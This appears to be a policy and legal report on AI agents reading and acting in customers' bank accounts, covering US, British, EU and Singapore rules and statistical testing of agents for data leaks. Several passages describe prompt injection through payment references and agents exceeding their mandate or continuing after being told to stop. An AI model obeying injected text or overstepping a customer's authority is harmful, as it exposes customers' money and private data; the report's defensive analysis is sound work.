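On 22 October 2026 the news site Axios reported that large American banks had found unvetted AI agents working inside customers' accounts. Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, names Morgan Stanley, Bank of America, JPMorgan Chase and Wells Fargo among the banks trying to contain the risk. Her unnamed sources said only that some of these banks knew of unauthorised access. CBS News covered the report the next day and interviewed Mills.

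In most cases the customer had given the agent her username and password. Most banks forbid this, so the access was unauthorised only in the sense that the bank had not agreed to it. Some banks had also tracked agents that contacted call centres or seemed to act without instructions. There is little evidence that agents acted without instructions. Morgan Stanley said it had seen no rogue agents on its platforms, and many banks cannot tell whether a customer directed an agent's actions.

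### How the banks responded

The banks had begun restricting agents before the Axios report. In September Meta launched Muse, a personal agent that can read a customer's accounts through Plaid. On 13 October JPMorgan's chief executive, Jamie Dimon, told investors that the bank would keep outside agents out of customer accounts. "You don't want rogue agents," he said. *‘You don’t want rogue agents’* (Hong, 2026) reports that JPMorgan blocks agents when it detects them using customers' passwords, but supports data sharing that customers authorise through open banking providers, which connect accounts to other apps.

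Albu (2026) reports in *Citi and Bank of America restrict AI agents from accessing accounts* that Citi also bars outside agents from logging in and allows some of these providers read-only access. Bank of America wants a person to approve any money that leaves an account.

The banks then changed their terms. From 27 October, a JPMorgan customer who gives an outside AI tool access to her account accepts all the risks and losses, even when the tool does something she did not intend. In November, Citi made customers bear the loss if such a tool leaks their login details or is hacked, but the new terms do not cover Citi's own agents.

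Wells Fargo's terms of 24 November treat an agent's instructions as the customer's own, even if the agent exceeds its mandate (Colliander 2026, in *Bankerna*). A customer who withdraws an agent's permission must keep proof of this and show it to the bank on request. Wells Fargo explains that it cannot always see when customers give or withdraw permission, because they can do so outside its systems.

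In December, PYMNTS's *Regulators Take Closer Look at Banks’ Agentic AI Policies* (2026) reported that regulators were looking at whether such liability policies are unfair.

### Who discloses the data?

Suppose the customer with the unexplained 84-euro payment asks her own AI agent about it instead of the bank's. The agent logs in with her password, reads the page and sends its text to the supplier's language model.

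The bank has shown the record to someone who appeared to be the customer, and the customer has passed it on. She is free to reveal her own affairs, so the bank has probably not broken its duty of secrecy. Its position is weaker if it keeps letting the agent log in after she has told the bank that she no longer trusts the agent.

The record also loses much of its legal protection when it leaves the bank. Bank secrecy does not normally bind the agent's supplier. In the United States, Regulation P limits what a company may do with data it receives from a financial institution, but those limits probably do not apply if the agent obtained the data through the customer's own login. Data protection law still applies in Europe and Britain.

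The supplier's terms may also be less protective. Unlike the business versions that banks buy, consumer versions of the same assistants often use conversations for training unless the user changes a setting.

Her consent also does not cover the other people in her records. A friend who sent her money has not agreed to let Meta or OpenAI read his name and the payment reference. The European Data Protection Board calls such people "silent parties". In its 2020 guidance, it accepted that a licensed account service may process their data to serve the customer, but generally not for other purposes.

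The bank may not know that any of this has happened. In a survey by Darwinium, which sells fraud detection software, 52% of banks could not distinguish good agent traffic from bad, compared with about 40% across all industries, according to American Banker's *As agentic commerce grows, risks abound*. If the customer's former partner still knows her password, he can set an agent to check her payments every morning. His agent may look exactly like hers to the bank. If she later asks who has viewed her account, the bank's log will show every login as hers.

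### Passwords, browsers and data connections

An agent can access the customer's account with a shared password, by controlling the customer's browser, or through a data connection the bank has agreed to.

| | Shared password | Control of the browser | Data connection |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the agent uses | Her username and password | A session she has already opened | A token, a code that stands for limited permission |
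| What it can read | Everything she can | Everything on the pages it opens | The accounts and types of data she selected |
| Can it move money? | Yes, unless a second factor stops it | Yes, unless a second factor stops it | No, if the token is read-only |
| What the bank sees | A login, perhaps from an unfamiliar computer | Her usual device | A named company |
| How she ends access | Changes her password | Logs out and removes the agent | Cancels the token |

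If an agent has the customer's password and can read her email or text messages, it may find the second-factor code and complete the check itself, as Akoya (2026) warns. The weakness is real, although Akoya sells data connections and so benefits if banks abandon passwords. A fingerprint check on the customer's phone still needs her finger, but she might approve it without looking closely.

A customer whose agent controls her browser can type the password herself instead of giving it to the agent. But the agent may send the text or a picture of each page to the model provider. It also reads any text that strangers have written on the page, including payment references, so prompt injection can affect it as easily as it can affect the bank's own agent. The bank cannot add a filter between the page and the customer's model.

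With a data connection, the customer logs in on a page the bank controls and chooses which accounts to share. The bank then issues a token to a company such as Plaid. Because the bank is sending customer information to another company, it needs a legal ground, usually her consent.

Read-only access protects her money better than her privacy. Through Plaid, Muse can receive balances, transactions, investment holdings and mortgage information, far more than it needs to explain one card payment.

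A bank can also open its own platform to outside assistants and limit what they do. In August 2026 the German bank Scalable Capital let customers use ChatGPT, Claude and Grok to analyse their portfolios and place trades. According to Hong, customers had to approve each trade, and the assistants could not make payments or withdraw money.

### When the supplier needs a licence in Europe and Britain

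Under PSD2, a company must register with a financial supervisor if it provides an account information service. Such a service gives a customer consolidated information online about one or more payment accounts she holds with other companies. British law uses nearly the same definition and adds that the information may be in its original form or processed, so the definition can cover a written answer from a language model.

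Neither law mentions AI agents. Applied to them, the definition probably works as follows:

- A supplier whose servers log in to customers' accounts and answer questions about them needs to register.
- A supplier that gets the data from a licensed company may still be providing the service, because it is the one that gives the customer the information. It can register itself or act as the licensed company's official agent.
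- A supplier whose agent also starts payments from the account needs full authorisation as a payment initiation service.
- A program that runs entirely on the customer's own computer is probably her tool and not a service.

Browser agents fall between the first case and the last. The program runs on the customer's computer, but the model that reads the page usually runs on the supplier's. A supervisor could reasonably treat this as an online service, though a supplier would argue that it sells a general browser tool and that the customer opened the account herself.

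A registered provider may read only the accounts the customer has designated. It needs her explicit consent, must identify itself to the bank in each session, and may use the data only for the service she requested. That last restriction would make it very hard to train a general model on her payments.

Registration also limits what the bank can do. A European bank must give a licensed provider access without requiring a contract. It can refuse only for objective, documented reasons connected with unauthorised or fraudulent access, and must report the refusal to its supervisor. It therefore could not exclude every outside agent as JPMorgan has, but it can refuse a company that logs in with the customer's password without identifying itself. The customer must still pass strong customer authentication when she first connects the service.

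These rights cover payment accounts, not mortgages or most investments. Britain's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 lets ministers create similar schemes for other products.

### Section 1033 and the meaning of "representative"

The United States has no equivalent licence. Section 1033 of the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 requires financial companies to give a consumer electronic information about her accounts when she asks, subject to rules from the CFPB. The bureau did not finish those rules until October 2024.

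The 2024 rule would make banks share at least 24 months of transactions, free, with companies the customer authorises. Banks would have to provide a data connection that does not use the customer's ordinary password. The company could collect, use and keep only what it reasonably needed for the service she wanted, and would need her permission again after a year. The largest banks were to comply from April 2026.

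A Kentucky bank and two banking associations sued the day the CFPB issued the rule in 2024. In May 2025, under new leadership, the bureau told the court that the rule was unlawful. In July it decided to rewrite the rule, and in August it asked for comments on fees, security, privacy and who may request data on a consumer's behalf. In October 2025 the court barred the bureau from enforcing the rule until it had finished reconsidering it. As of December 2026, no replacement appears to be in force, so American data connections depend mainly on contracts between banks and companies such as Plaid.

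The statute defines "consumer" to include "an agent, trustee, or representative acting on behalf of an individual". Congress wrote this in 2010 and meant "agent" in the legal sense, a person or company with authority to act for someone else. Software cannot hold such authority or owe duties, so the representative, if there is one, is the company that supplies the software.

Whether that company qualifies depends on how broadly one reads the definition. In 2024 the CFPB included any company that the customer had properly authorised, which would let Meta or OpenAI request her data. The banks argued that agents, trustees and representatives all owe special duties of loyalty, and that an app with ordinary terms of service does not. On the banks' reading, Meta or OpenAI would first have to accept a duty to put her interests ahead of their own.

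Hedges argues in *Who Does the Agent Work For?* that AI agents do not work for the consumer, because the platforms behind them use customers' data to build profiles that customers neither see nor control. Hedges, a former chief data officer of Visa, is writing about bank strategy and does not interpret the statute. But a supplier that profits from such profiles would struggle to meet the stricter test.

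An agent that runs entirely on the customer's own computer may avoid the problem, because the customer could argue that she is requesting the data herself through a program.

### When a customer gives an agent her access device

Regulation E, the main federal rule on consumers' electronic transfers, limits a customer's losses when someone moves money from her account without authority. For example, if she reports a lost or stolen card within two business days, she usually loses at most $50. The protection is much weaker if she gave someone access herself.

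An "access device" is a card, code or other means, such as a banking password, that a consumer may use to make electronic transfers. A transfer is unauthorised if someone else makes it without actual authority and the consumer receives no benefit. It does not count as unauthorised if she "furnished" the access device to that person, unless she has already told the bank that the person is no longer authorised. The official commentary gives the example of a relative or co-worker who exceeds the authority she gave, and she is fully liable for those transfers.

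The wording does not fit software well, because the regulation defines a "person" as a human being or an organisation. Suppose the customer tells her agent to pay a 90 dollar bill and it pays 900. A court could reason in several ways:

- The agent is her tool, so she made the transfer herself.
- The supplier is a person to whom she gave her password, so the exclusion applies.
- No person made the transfer, so it does not meet the definition of an unauthorised transfer.

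The customer would probably bear the loss on each reading, although she might have a claim against the supplier. Colliander notes that no court or regulator has yet decided whether an AI agent counts as someone the customer has authorised.

The customer has a better argument that a transfer was unauthorised if a thief steals her password from the supplier. The thief had no authority to make the transfer, and she did not give him the password. Under the commentary, a transfer is unauthorised if someone obtained the access device by fraud or robbery, and a bank cannot increase the customer's liability because she was careless. A contract cannot waive these rights, so Citi's clause on hacked AI tools may have little effect when a thief transfers a consumer's money. Wells Fargo and JPMorgan state that their new terms apply only as far as the law allows.

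Prompt injection is a harder case because the agent the customer let into her account makes the transfer, but on an attacker's instruction. She could argue that the attacker initiated the transfer, while the bank could reply that her agent merely exceeded its authority.

It is also uncertain whether a customer "furnishes" an access device when she logs in herself and lets an agent control her browser. The open session might count as another means of access. A read-only token should not count, because nobody can use it to make a transfer.

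Wells Fargo's demand that a customer prove she has withdrawn her agent's permission appears to go beyond the regulation, which requires only that she notify the bank. Under the statute, the bank also has the burden of proving that a disputed transfer was authorised. The bank's terms do not clearly resolve a case raised by Elaine Duffus, a consultant at Wolters Kluwer, in which the agent carries on even though the customer can prove she told it to stop.

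Regulation E does nothing for her privacy. An agent that reads several years of statements and leaks them has made no transfer.

### Blocking, charging and customer choice

The best argument for blocking agents is that a bank cannot protect an account if it does not know who is using it. Dimon described this as a risk to both clients and JPMorgan. The danger extends beyond banking websites. In September 2026, an international group of banks warned that shopping agents could expose card details and weaken payment security (Revell, 2026, *Banks warn AI shopping agents could increase risk of scams*).

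American law gives this argument some support. In *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), a company had entered Facebook accounts with the users' permission. A federal appeals court held that after Facebook told the company to stop, the users' permission was no longer enough under federal computer crime law. The court compared the case to a bank with safe deposit boxes, where a visitor needs permission from both the owner of the box and the bank.

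The argument for charging is that handling data requests costs banks money. CNBC reported in July 2025 that companies collecting data for other apps had made about 1.9 billion requests to JPMorgan the month before, and that customers had initiated only 13% of them. Plaid has since agreed to pay JPMorgan for access. AI agents could add many more requests if they check accounts continuously.

But banks also have money at stake. The national average interest rate on American checking accounts is 0.1%, and Apollo's chief economist warned that AI assistants could automatically move idle cash into accounts that pay between 3.3% and 5%. A customer with $10,000 would then earn at least $330 a year instead of $10. Albu relays his estimate that if JPMorgan, Bank of America and Wells Fargo paid 3% on their non-interest-bearing deposits, it would cost them $47 billion a year, close to half their combined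 annual earnings.

These figures are also the best argument for customer choice. A customer gains from an agent that compares banks, and her own bank has little reason to let its agent recommend a competitor. But the economist also saw a danger in widespread use of such agents, because banks fund loans with cheap deposits. Regulators have privately welcomed the restrictions, according to Albu.

Hedges doesn't completely trust either side's agents. He argues that a bank's agent would also lose customers' trust if it tried to sell them more products. He proposes that banks let customers decide which data go to which AI platform, and remove identifying signals such as device details before the platform receives them. He cites a finding that 57% of bank customers worldwide would consider an outside AI agent if their bank did not offer one.

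Confidentiality justifies a ban on shared passwords much better than a ban on data connections. A company that logs in with the customer's password can reach everything in the account without the bank knowing who it is, whereas a data connection identifies the company to the bank and lets the customer limit what it reads. A bank that also blocks data connections, or makes them unaffordable, may push customers back to sharing passwords and using browser agents that are harder to detect.

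### Giving agents an identity of their own

*Why Major Banks Are Reining in Agentic AI* (Daly, 2026) suggests that digital identities for agents could solve many of these problems. An agent would then log in as itself, on behalf of a named customer and with fewer permissions than she has.

The formula for the bank's own agent needs only one more set. *Q*(*m*) is the set of records that match the request, and *R*(*c*) the records that customer *c* may see. If *P*(*g*, *c*) is the set of records that she has allowed her agent *g* to read, the bank should return only

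*Q*(*m*) ∩ *R*(*c*) ∩ *P*(*g*, *c*).

For the question about the 84 euros, *P* could contain last month's card payments and expire the same evening. An injected instruction could still make the agent misuse those payments, but the agent would have no access to her mortgage. The bank would hold the permission, so she could cancel it there, and neither side would need the proof of withdrawal that Wells Fargo now demands.

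Existing tokens usually identify a company but not the particular agent or task. Meta and Sierra, a company that makes AI for customer service, are developing a standard called Poppy, which is meant to show a company that an agent is acting for a particular customer with her permission, whether she is buying a sweater or applying for a mortgage. Meta declined to tell Hong whether Muse could still offer financial help if more banks blocked agents.

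Payment schemes are further along. Under Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol, launched in 2025, an agent signs its requests with a cryptographic key, so a shop can check which agent is visiting. Google's Agent Payments Protocol, from the same year, uses signed "mandates" to record what the customer authorised. Robinhood gives agents separate accounts with isolated funds, spending limits and a kill switch, though the customer bears the risk, according to American Banker. These designs mainly limit how much money an agent can lose, so a bank would need separate limits on what the agent can read.

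A verified identity shows which agent is making a request, but not whether the agent is still doing what the customer wants. Verification also depends on suppliers choosing to use it. If banks block every agent that identifies itself, suppliers will have a reason to keep using the customer's login.

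## Does model risk management cover language models?

In the United States, model risk management mostly does not cover language models. Since 17 April 2026, the federal guidance on how banks should test and monitor their models has excluded generative and agentic AI. A bank must still control the risks of its agent, but the federal agencies have set no standard for doing so. The British equivalent probably covers such agents, though only at some banks.

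### From SR 11-7 to SR 26-2

Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks relied on models that underestimated how closely losses would move together under stress. Too few people inside the banks challenged the results, according to an American Banker opinion piece, *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered*. In April 2011 the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued guidance known as SR 11-7 to prevent a repeat.

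SR 11-7 asked banks to document how they built each model, have independent people validate it and keep checking its results. Its central idea was "effective challenge", meaning critical review by experts with enough independence and authority to get a model changed. It defined a model as a quantitative method that turns input data into quantitative estimates. A credit model that gives a borrower a 2% chance of default clearly qualifies, and the bank can later compare its predictions with actual defaults. A language model is harder to classify because it calculates a probability for each possible next word, but the customer receives text rather than a quantitative estimate.

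The agencies replaced SR 11-7 with new guidance, which the Federal Reserve calls SR 26-2. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), Bulletin 2026-13, also withdrew older documents on credit scoring and on models that detect money laundering. The new guidance defines a model as a "complex quantitative method, system, or approach" that uses theory from statistics, economics or finance to turn data into numerical estimates. Simple arithmetic and software that only follows fixed rules do not count as models.

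A footnote in the Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* excludes generative and agentic AI because they are "novel and rapidly evolving". The guidance still covers other kinds of AI. A bank's agent usually combines several programs, so the guidance may apply to only some of them.

| Part of the agent | Does SR 26-2 cover it? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Language model that writes replies and tool calls | No | It is generative AI |
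| Filter that scores payment references for planted instructions | Probably, unless the filter is itself generative | It produces a statistical estimate |
| Fraud score that the agent looks up before a transfer | Yes | It is a conventional statistical model |
| Software that limits each search to the logged-in customer | No | It follows fixed rules |

The guidance is mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets, and it is not binding. Supervisors will not criticize a bank merely for ignoring it, but they can act if poor model risk management leads to a violation of law or an unsafe or unsound practice.

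Under the footnote, a bank's own risk management and governance practices should still determine the controls for any system outside the guidance. A bank could therefore not use the exclusion to excuse launching an agent without checking whether it showed customers each other's payments. The security guidelines under the Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act, which are enforceable, would apply in any case.

Even without the exclusion, the guidance would be a poor fit for confidentiality. It defines model risk as the potential for "adverse financial consequences". If the agent tells a customer's former partner which supermarket the customer now uses, the bank may lose no money. A validator who followed the guidance closely could spend weeks testing the accuracy of the agent's answers without checking who received them.

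### The missing request for information

In April the agencies said they planned to ask the public about banks' use of AI, including generative and agentic AI, "in the near future". It is unclear whether they have. Goodwin's *OCC Report Signals AI Governance Guidance Is on the Horizon* (2026) still described the request as a plan in May. News reports on the OCC's November guidance for examiners, such as Schroeder's *US bank regulator issues first-ever AI guidance for examiners* (2026), do not mention a request.

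Quartz (2026) reported in June that examiners were already adapting their existing tools for model risk, suppliers and consumer protection. They paid particular attention to whether AI tools were using information they were not authorized to access. This question is closer to the confidentiality problem than anything in SR 26-2.

### The OCC's framework for examiners

The OCC's *Super Intelligence* (2026), issued on 4 November as Bulletin 2026-54, gives its examiners a framework for reviewing banks' use of AI. Following an executive order, the OCC now uses "super intelligence" for what it used to call artificial intelligence, so the term covers even an ordinary customer-service assistant. The agency prepared the document with AI assistance, and a person reviewed, edited and approved it.

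Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) summarises the framework's sixteen components. The first is permitted use. Before launch, a bank may write down what the agent is for, what it is not for, who can use it, which data and systems it can reach, and when a person should step in. For the agent that explains the 84 euro payment, this record might allow it to search the customer's card payments from the last 90 days and block a card, but not to change a phone number or read investigators' notes. An examiner could then compare the record with the software's actual permissions.

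A bank may next sort its uses of AI into risk tiers. The OCC suggests basing these on the possible consequences, how much the bank delegates to the software, and how closely people supervise it. Technical sophistication matters less, so in the agency's example, a simple rules-based agent that can start transactions could be riskier than an advanced model that only drafts internal text.

It would be a mistake for a bank to put every read-only agent in a low tier because of that example, since Morrison Foerster also lists data sensitivity and reversibility among the factors. If an agent tells a customer's former partner where the customer lives, the bank cannot reverse the disclosure the way it can refund a wrong payment of 84 euros.

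The privacy component covers consent, retention, deletion, suppliers and processing abroad. It also includes data minimisation, which Regulation P does not generally require. A bank may review these points again whenever the model, provider, data or purpose changes. Switching models can change how long the provider keeps prompts, so a review would be useful even if customers noticed no difference.

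The framework's data governance provisions are more useful for agents than most older rules because they cover data that the system creates. This includes prompts, replies, logs, customer feedback and embeddings, which are lists of numbers that let software search for text with a similar meaning. The agent's note that a customer "did not recognise the 84 euro payment" would therefore belong in the bank's records of what data it holds, along with any embedding of the note. If the bank deleted the note but kept the embedding, some of the note's meaning could remain.

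In its cybersecurity work, a bank may treat the agent's permissions and tools as part of the attack surface, everything an attacker could try to exploit. Letting an agent send email makes it easier to exploit through prompt injection, even if the model stays the same.

The component on operational resilience also mentions outside AI agents that interact with a bank through the bank's own channels. These may include the software that customers of JPMorgan or Citi have been using to log in. A bank could, for example, plan for thousands of these agents requesting statements at once, or for attackers taking control of one supplier's agents. The framework contains no right of access for these agents and no instruction to block them.

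Nearly every sentence about what banks might do in the OCC's framework for examiners uses "may" or "could". The OCC states explicitly that the framework sets no supervisory expectations for banks and creates no enforceable standards. Banks do not have to use it to assess their own AI, according to Newsroom America's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Examiners' Review of Super Intelligence Use* (2026). They also do not have to define a separate appetite for AI risk, and examiners should not treat AI as a separate risk category. The OCC avoids implying that banks must add up their AI risks across the company.

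The document will probably have more influence in practice than this suggests. Schroeder notes that banks typically comply closely with such guidance. Banks have good reason to prepare answers to questions they know their examiners may ask.

### State examiners and attorneys general

State supervisors published their own material first. On 16 September 2026 the Conference of State Bank Supervisors released a resource to help state examiners assess AI, according to the release carried by Targeted News Service. It covers state-chartered banks and state-licensed nonbank companies. *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (Pape, 2026) describes the resource as a set of questions, documents and risk tiers that examiners may use. It includes generative AI, unlike SR 26-2 (PYMNTS, *State Regulators Give Banks an AI Exam Playbook as Federal Gap Persists*, 2026).

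State agencies supervise about 79% of American banks by number, but JPMorgan, Bank of America, Citi and Wells Fargo all run their main banks under national charters. The playbook therefore matters most for smaller banks, which SR 26-2 largely leaves to their own practices, and for payment and mortgage companies. By November, state regulators were making AI part of routine examinations, according to PYMNTS's *State Financial Regulators Bring AI Into the Examination Process* (2026).

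State attorneys general warned Congress in a September letter that AI threatens the financial system. Federal agencies had excluded agentic AI from their guidance that year, and the attorneys general wanted Congress to do the opposite, as Pape reported in *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system* (2026). The letter doesn't change anyone's duties. But state attorneys general can enforce consumer protection law against companies that leak customers' data, and the letter suggests that banks might meet resistance from them if federal supervisors do little.

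### How Britain differs

The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA) supervises British banks' financial soundness. Its supervisory statement on model risk management, SS1/23, took effect in May 2024 and does not exclude generative AI. The statement's definition of a model resembles the American one, with an important difference in what the model produces.

| | SR 11-7 (2011) | SR 26-2 (2026) | SS1/23 (2024) |
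|---|---|---|---|
| Output of a model | Quantitative estimates | Quantitative estimates | Quantitative or qualitative |
| Generative AI | Not mentioned | Excluded | Not excluded |
| Main audience | Banks in general | Banks with over $30 billion in assets | Banks with approval to calculate capital using their own models |
| Status | Guidance | Guidance; ignoring it brings no criticism in itself | The supervisor's expectations |

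An agent probably counts as a model under SS1/23 because it uses statistical methods to produce qualitative outputs, such as a written answer about a card payment. The bank should therefore list it in its model inventory, assign it to a risk tier and have independent staff validate it. A senior manager should be responsible for the whole model risk management framework. Language models also use unstructured data and are hard to explain, both of which the PRA treats as signs of a complex model.

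SS1/23 is still an incomplete safeguard for customers' confidential information. It does not formally apply to banks that calculate their capital with the regulators' standard formulas, as many smaller banks do. Like the American guidance, it also focuses on bad business decisions and financial loss, so a British validator would have to add a test for leaks.

### Was the exclusion a good idea?

One argument for the exclusion is that banks cannot get the evidence for language models that they normally use to validate a supplier's model. The Federal Reserve expects banks to understand such a model's design, development data and performance. They can usually obtain enough of this information for a credit score, but they cannot inspect the training data or parameters of a leading commercial language model, and even its developer cannot fully explain why it produced a particular sentence. If examiners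 had insisted on the usual evidence, banks might have not offered useful agents or might have produced long documents that proved little.

The American Bankers Association welcomed the new guidance for leaving room for responsible innovation. The American Banker piece is otherwise critical but agrees that SR 11-7 was a poor fit. Campbell reported in *Bowman* (2026) that Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, wants lighter oversight of low-risk AI. Rules written in April 2026 might also have quickly become outdated. In *Bank examiners already have a good template for regulating AI*, Harker (2026) argues that examiners can use existing tools to ensure these systems operate safely.

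The objection is that the agencies removed a framework without replacing it. The same American Banker piece warns that examiners will still ask how a bank tests its agents and who challenges the results, and the bank will have to guess which answers they will accept. It adds that the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, had found SR 11-7 to be a rule despite its label. But that finding was about the Congressional Review Act, which requires agencies to send their rules to Congress. The Act also covers many documents that aren't binding, so the finding is weak evidence that SR 26-2 will bind banks in practice.

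A better argument is that validating models one at a time can miss problems that arise when agents pass work to one another. Under SR 11-7, each model had an owner and an independent validator. Suppose one agent summarises a customer's complaint and includes an internal fraud flag, which its permissions allow because only staff will read the summary. A second agent then emails the summary to the customer. Each agent could pass its own test, and the leak would appear only when the bank tested them together.

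Contracts do not fill the gap either. American Banker's *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction* defends the flexibility of SR 26-2 but notes that a contract with a model provider may protect the data without settling where the model's output goes. The federal agencies' proposed guidance on suppliers would leave banks liable for their providers' actions, according to Morrison Foerster's *Banking Agencies Issue Proposed Updated Third-Party Risk Management Guidance* (2026).

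On confidentiality, the critics are right about the gap but probably wrong to regret the loss of SR 11-7. Under that framework, banks would have tested whether the agent's answers were sound, but a sound answer can still go to the wrong person. Banks lack an agreed way to test for that.

### Testing an agent for leaks

A bank first needs a definition of a leak that software can check. As before, let *R*(*c*) be the records that the logged-in customer *c* may see. A test conversation fails if a reply, an email, a payment reference or a stored note contains customer information from outside *R*(*c*), or if the agent sends information from *R*(*c*) to anyone other than *c*. Revealing an internal note, such as one about a suspicious activity report, should also count as a failure.

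The bank can then fill a copy of its systems with invented customers, each with merchants and amounts that appear nowhere else. If only customer B has paid 84.17 euros to an invented café, and the café's name appears in customer A's chat, a text search will find the leak. A paraphrase such as "a café in Lyon" is harder to catch, so a person or another model also has to check the replies.

Suppose the agent completes *n* independent test conversations without a leak, and let *p* be its true leak rate per conversation. The probability of such a clean result is

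(1 − *p*)ⁿ.

The 95% upper bound on the leak rate is the value of *p* that makes this probability 5%. If the true rate were any higher, a clean result would occur less than one time in twenty. Taking logarithms gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so the bound is approximately

*p* = 3/*n*.

| Tests without a leak | 95% upper bound on the leak rate | Leaks this allows in a million conversations |
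|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 10,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1,000 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 100 |
| 3,000,000 | 0.0001% | 1 |

A bank's assistant could pass 3,000 tests without a leak and still leak in 0.1% of conversations, or 1,000 in a million. At that rate, Wells Fargo's assistant would have leaked about 245,000 times in 2024 if each of its interactions were a separate conversation. The true rate may be far lower, or even zero, but 3,000 clean tests are not enough evidence to establish that.

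The bound also holds only if the checker notices every leak. If the checker misses one in five, the bound rises to 3.75/*n*, or 0.125% after 3,000 tests. Even with a perfect checker, one detected leak in 3,000 tests raises the bound to about 0.16%. The bank would presumably then fix the fault, and would have to restart the count because the earlier tests were of a different system.

Making test conversations independent is harder than making many of them. A bank could take 30 questions and have a model reword each one 100 times, but if none of the 30 involves two customers with the same name, none of the 3,000 conversations will reveal a search tool that mixes up such customers. Some faults appear only when many people use the service at once. The ChatGPT fault of March 2023 depended on someone cancelling a request at the wrong moment, and tests run one after another might never have triggered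 it.

### Why attackers and updates weaken the bound

The bound applies to the average over conversations like those in the test, but an attacker does not choose conversations at random. A particular payment reference might make the agent leak half the time, yet occur by chance in fewer than one conversation in a billion. An attacker who discovered it could use it every day, even though it would barely affect the average and 3,000 ordinary tests would almost certainly miss it.

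Attackers can also keep trying. If each attempt has a 0.1% chance of success and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of 1,000 succeeds is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, about 63%. Real attackers also learn from their failures. A bank therefore needs limits on repeated attempts and separate tests by people who are trying to break the agent. If these testers fail, that shows only that their methods didn't work, so the 3/*n* formula does not give an upper bound on a more skilled attacker's chance of success.

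The provider may also update the system without telling the bank, by replacing the model behind the same product name or changing a safety filter. The bank's 3,000 clean tests would then apply to a version its customers no longer use. Morrison Foerster notes that the OCC's framework allows the scope and frequency of testing to take account of continuously updated models, but the framework sets no schedule.

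A bank can ask the provider for a fixed version of the model and advance notice of changes, then repeat the tests before it switches to a new version. It can also run some tests every night. At 300 a night, it would need ten nights to reach the 0.1% bound. If the provider changed the model after the fifth night without notice, the new model would have passed only 1,500 tests by the tenth, so its bound would be 0.2%.

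The software that limits each search to *R*(*c*) follows fixed rules, so the bank can check it in a different way. Engineers can read the code and confirm that no customer number written by the model reaches the records system. Their conclusion holds whatever an attacker writes and whichever model the bank uses. They would need to repeat the review whenever the bank adds a tool, because the new tool may have its own route to the records.

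## What do supervisors outside the United States expect?

Supervisors outside the United States mostly expect banks to control AI agents under existing duties. Singapore has written the most about agents, but its guidelines on AI risk, issued in October 2026, take effect only in October 2027. The European Union's binding AI law requires very little of a chatbot that explains card payments.

A bank preparing to launch a customer-facing AI agent needs to know which customer data the agent may access, what to test first, when a person must step in and what to tell customers. It also needs to know whether the text covering these points is binding.

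### Singapore's guidelines on AI risk

MAS, Singapore's bank supervisor, consulted on draft guidelines from November 2025 to January 2026 and issued the final version on 7 October 2026. The guidelines apply to every financial institution and all forms of AI. Digital Policy Alert confirms that this includes generative AI and AI agents. The American guidance on model risk excludes both.

Banks can adopt the AI risk management guidelines from the Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS) in two stages. MAS expects them to meet the sections on oversight and risk management systems from 7 October 2027, and those on life-cycle controls and capability by 7 October 2028 (Tan, 2026, *MAS rolls out AI risk management guidelines for Singapore's financial sector*). Life-cycle controls, the safeguards a bank applies from designing a system to retiring it, matter most for confidentiality. Although banks have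 until 2028 to meet that section, the secrecy duty in section 47 of the Banking Act applies from an agent's first conversation.

The board and senior management are responsible for overseeing AI risks and setting the bank's risk appetite. CNA's *Financial institutions remain accountable for third-party AI under new MAS guidelines* (2026) reports that a bank also remains accountable for AI in its services when another company develops, operates or provides it. If a model on an American company's computers reveals the 84 euro payment to a stranger, the bank is still accountable to MAS.

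How much a bank has to do depends on the risk, which the November 2025 draft proposed to measure by the AI's possible impact, its complexity and how heavily the bank relies on it. An agent that explains payments is complex, and the bank relies on it heavily if no employee sees the replies. The bank can more easily underestimate the agent's impact, because a leaked address may cost the bank nothing.

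According to Stephenson Harwood's summary, the draft called for controls in proportion to the risk, contingency plans for high-risk uses and regular human review. Customers would get fuller explanations when an AI decision significantly affects them. The draft also called for data that are representative, of high quality and fit for purpose. These data standards mainly concern quality, so a full year of accurate card payments could meet them and still be far more than the agent needs.

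MAS guidelines are not law. Ignoring them is not an offence and brings no civil penalty. But it can worsen MAS's assessment of a bank, so banks have a strong reason to comply. MAS plans to ask the industry in 2027 what further guidance on agents would be useful.

### The toolkit and the handbooks

Banks can already get practical help from a toolkit that MAS published on 20 March 2026. MAS developed it with a consortium of 24 members, including banks, insurers and capital market firms. The toolkit contains a handbook on putting AI risk management into practice, and Rahmat Lim & Partners' *MAS launches AI risk management toolkit for financial services sector* (2026) notes that it covers agentic as well as older AI. It comes with case studies from the participating companies.

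The handbook's four sections follow the structure of the draft guidelines, according to Rajah & Tann Asia. It came out more than six months before the final guidelines, so a bank that built its controls from the handbook should compare them with the October text. Singapore's banking association issued its own handbook on guardrails for generative AI in the same month. Both handbooks are industry advice, so a bank does not break any rule by departing from them.

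### How a runtime check would handle the 84 euros

The most detailed proposal for agents is *Safeguards for Agentic Finance at Runtime*, or SAFR, a white paper that MAS published with financial and technology companies on 3 July 2026. "Runtime" means while the agent is working, rather than during tests before launch. SAFR assumes that agents act too quickly for people to check each step, so software has to do it.

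Baker McKenzie (2026) divides the framework into three parts: what the agent has authority to do, how the bank assesses a proposed action, and which records the bank keeps in case the outcome is unintended. The assessment happens at a checkpoint between the agent's decision and its execution. According to Charltons Quantum's *Singapore*, software at the checkpoint intercepts the action, compares it with the agent's mandate and the bank's policies, records the result, then runs or blocks the action. The bank can also have the checkpoint hold an action for human review.

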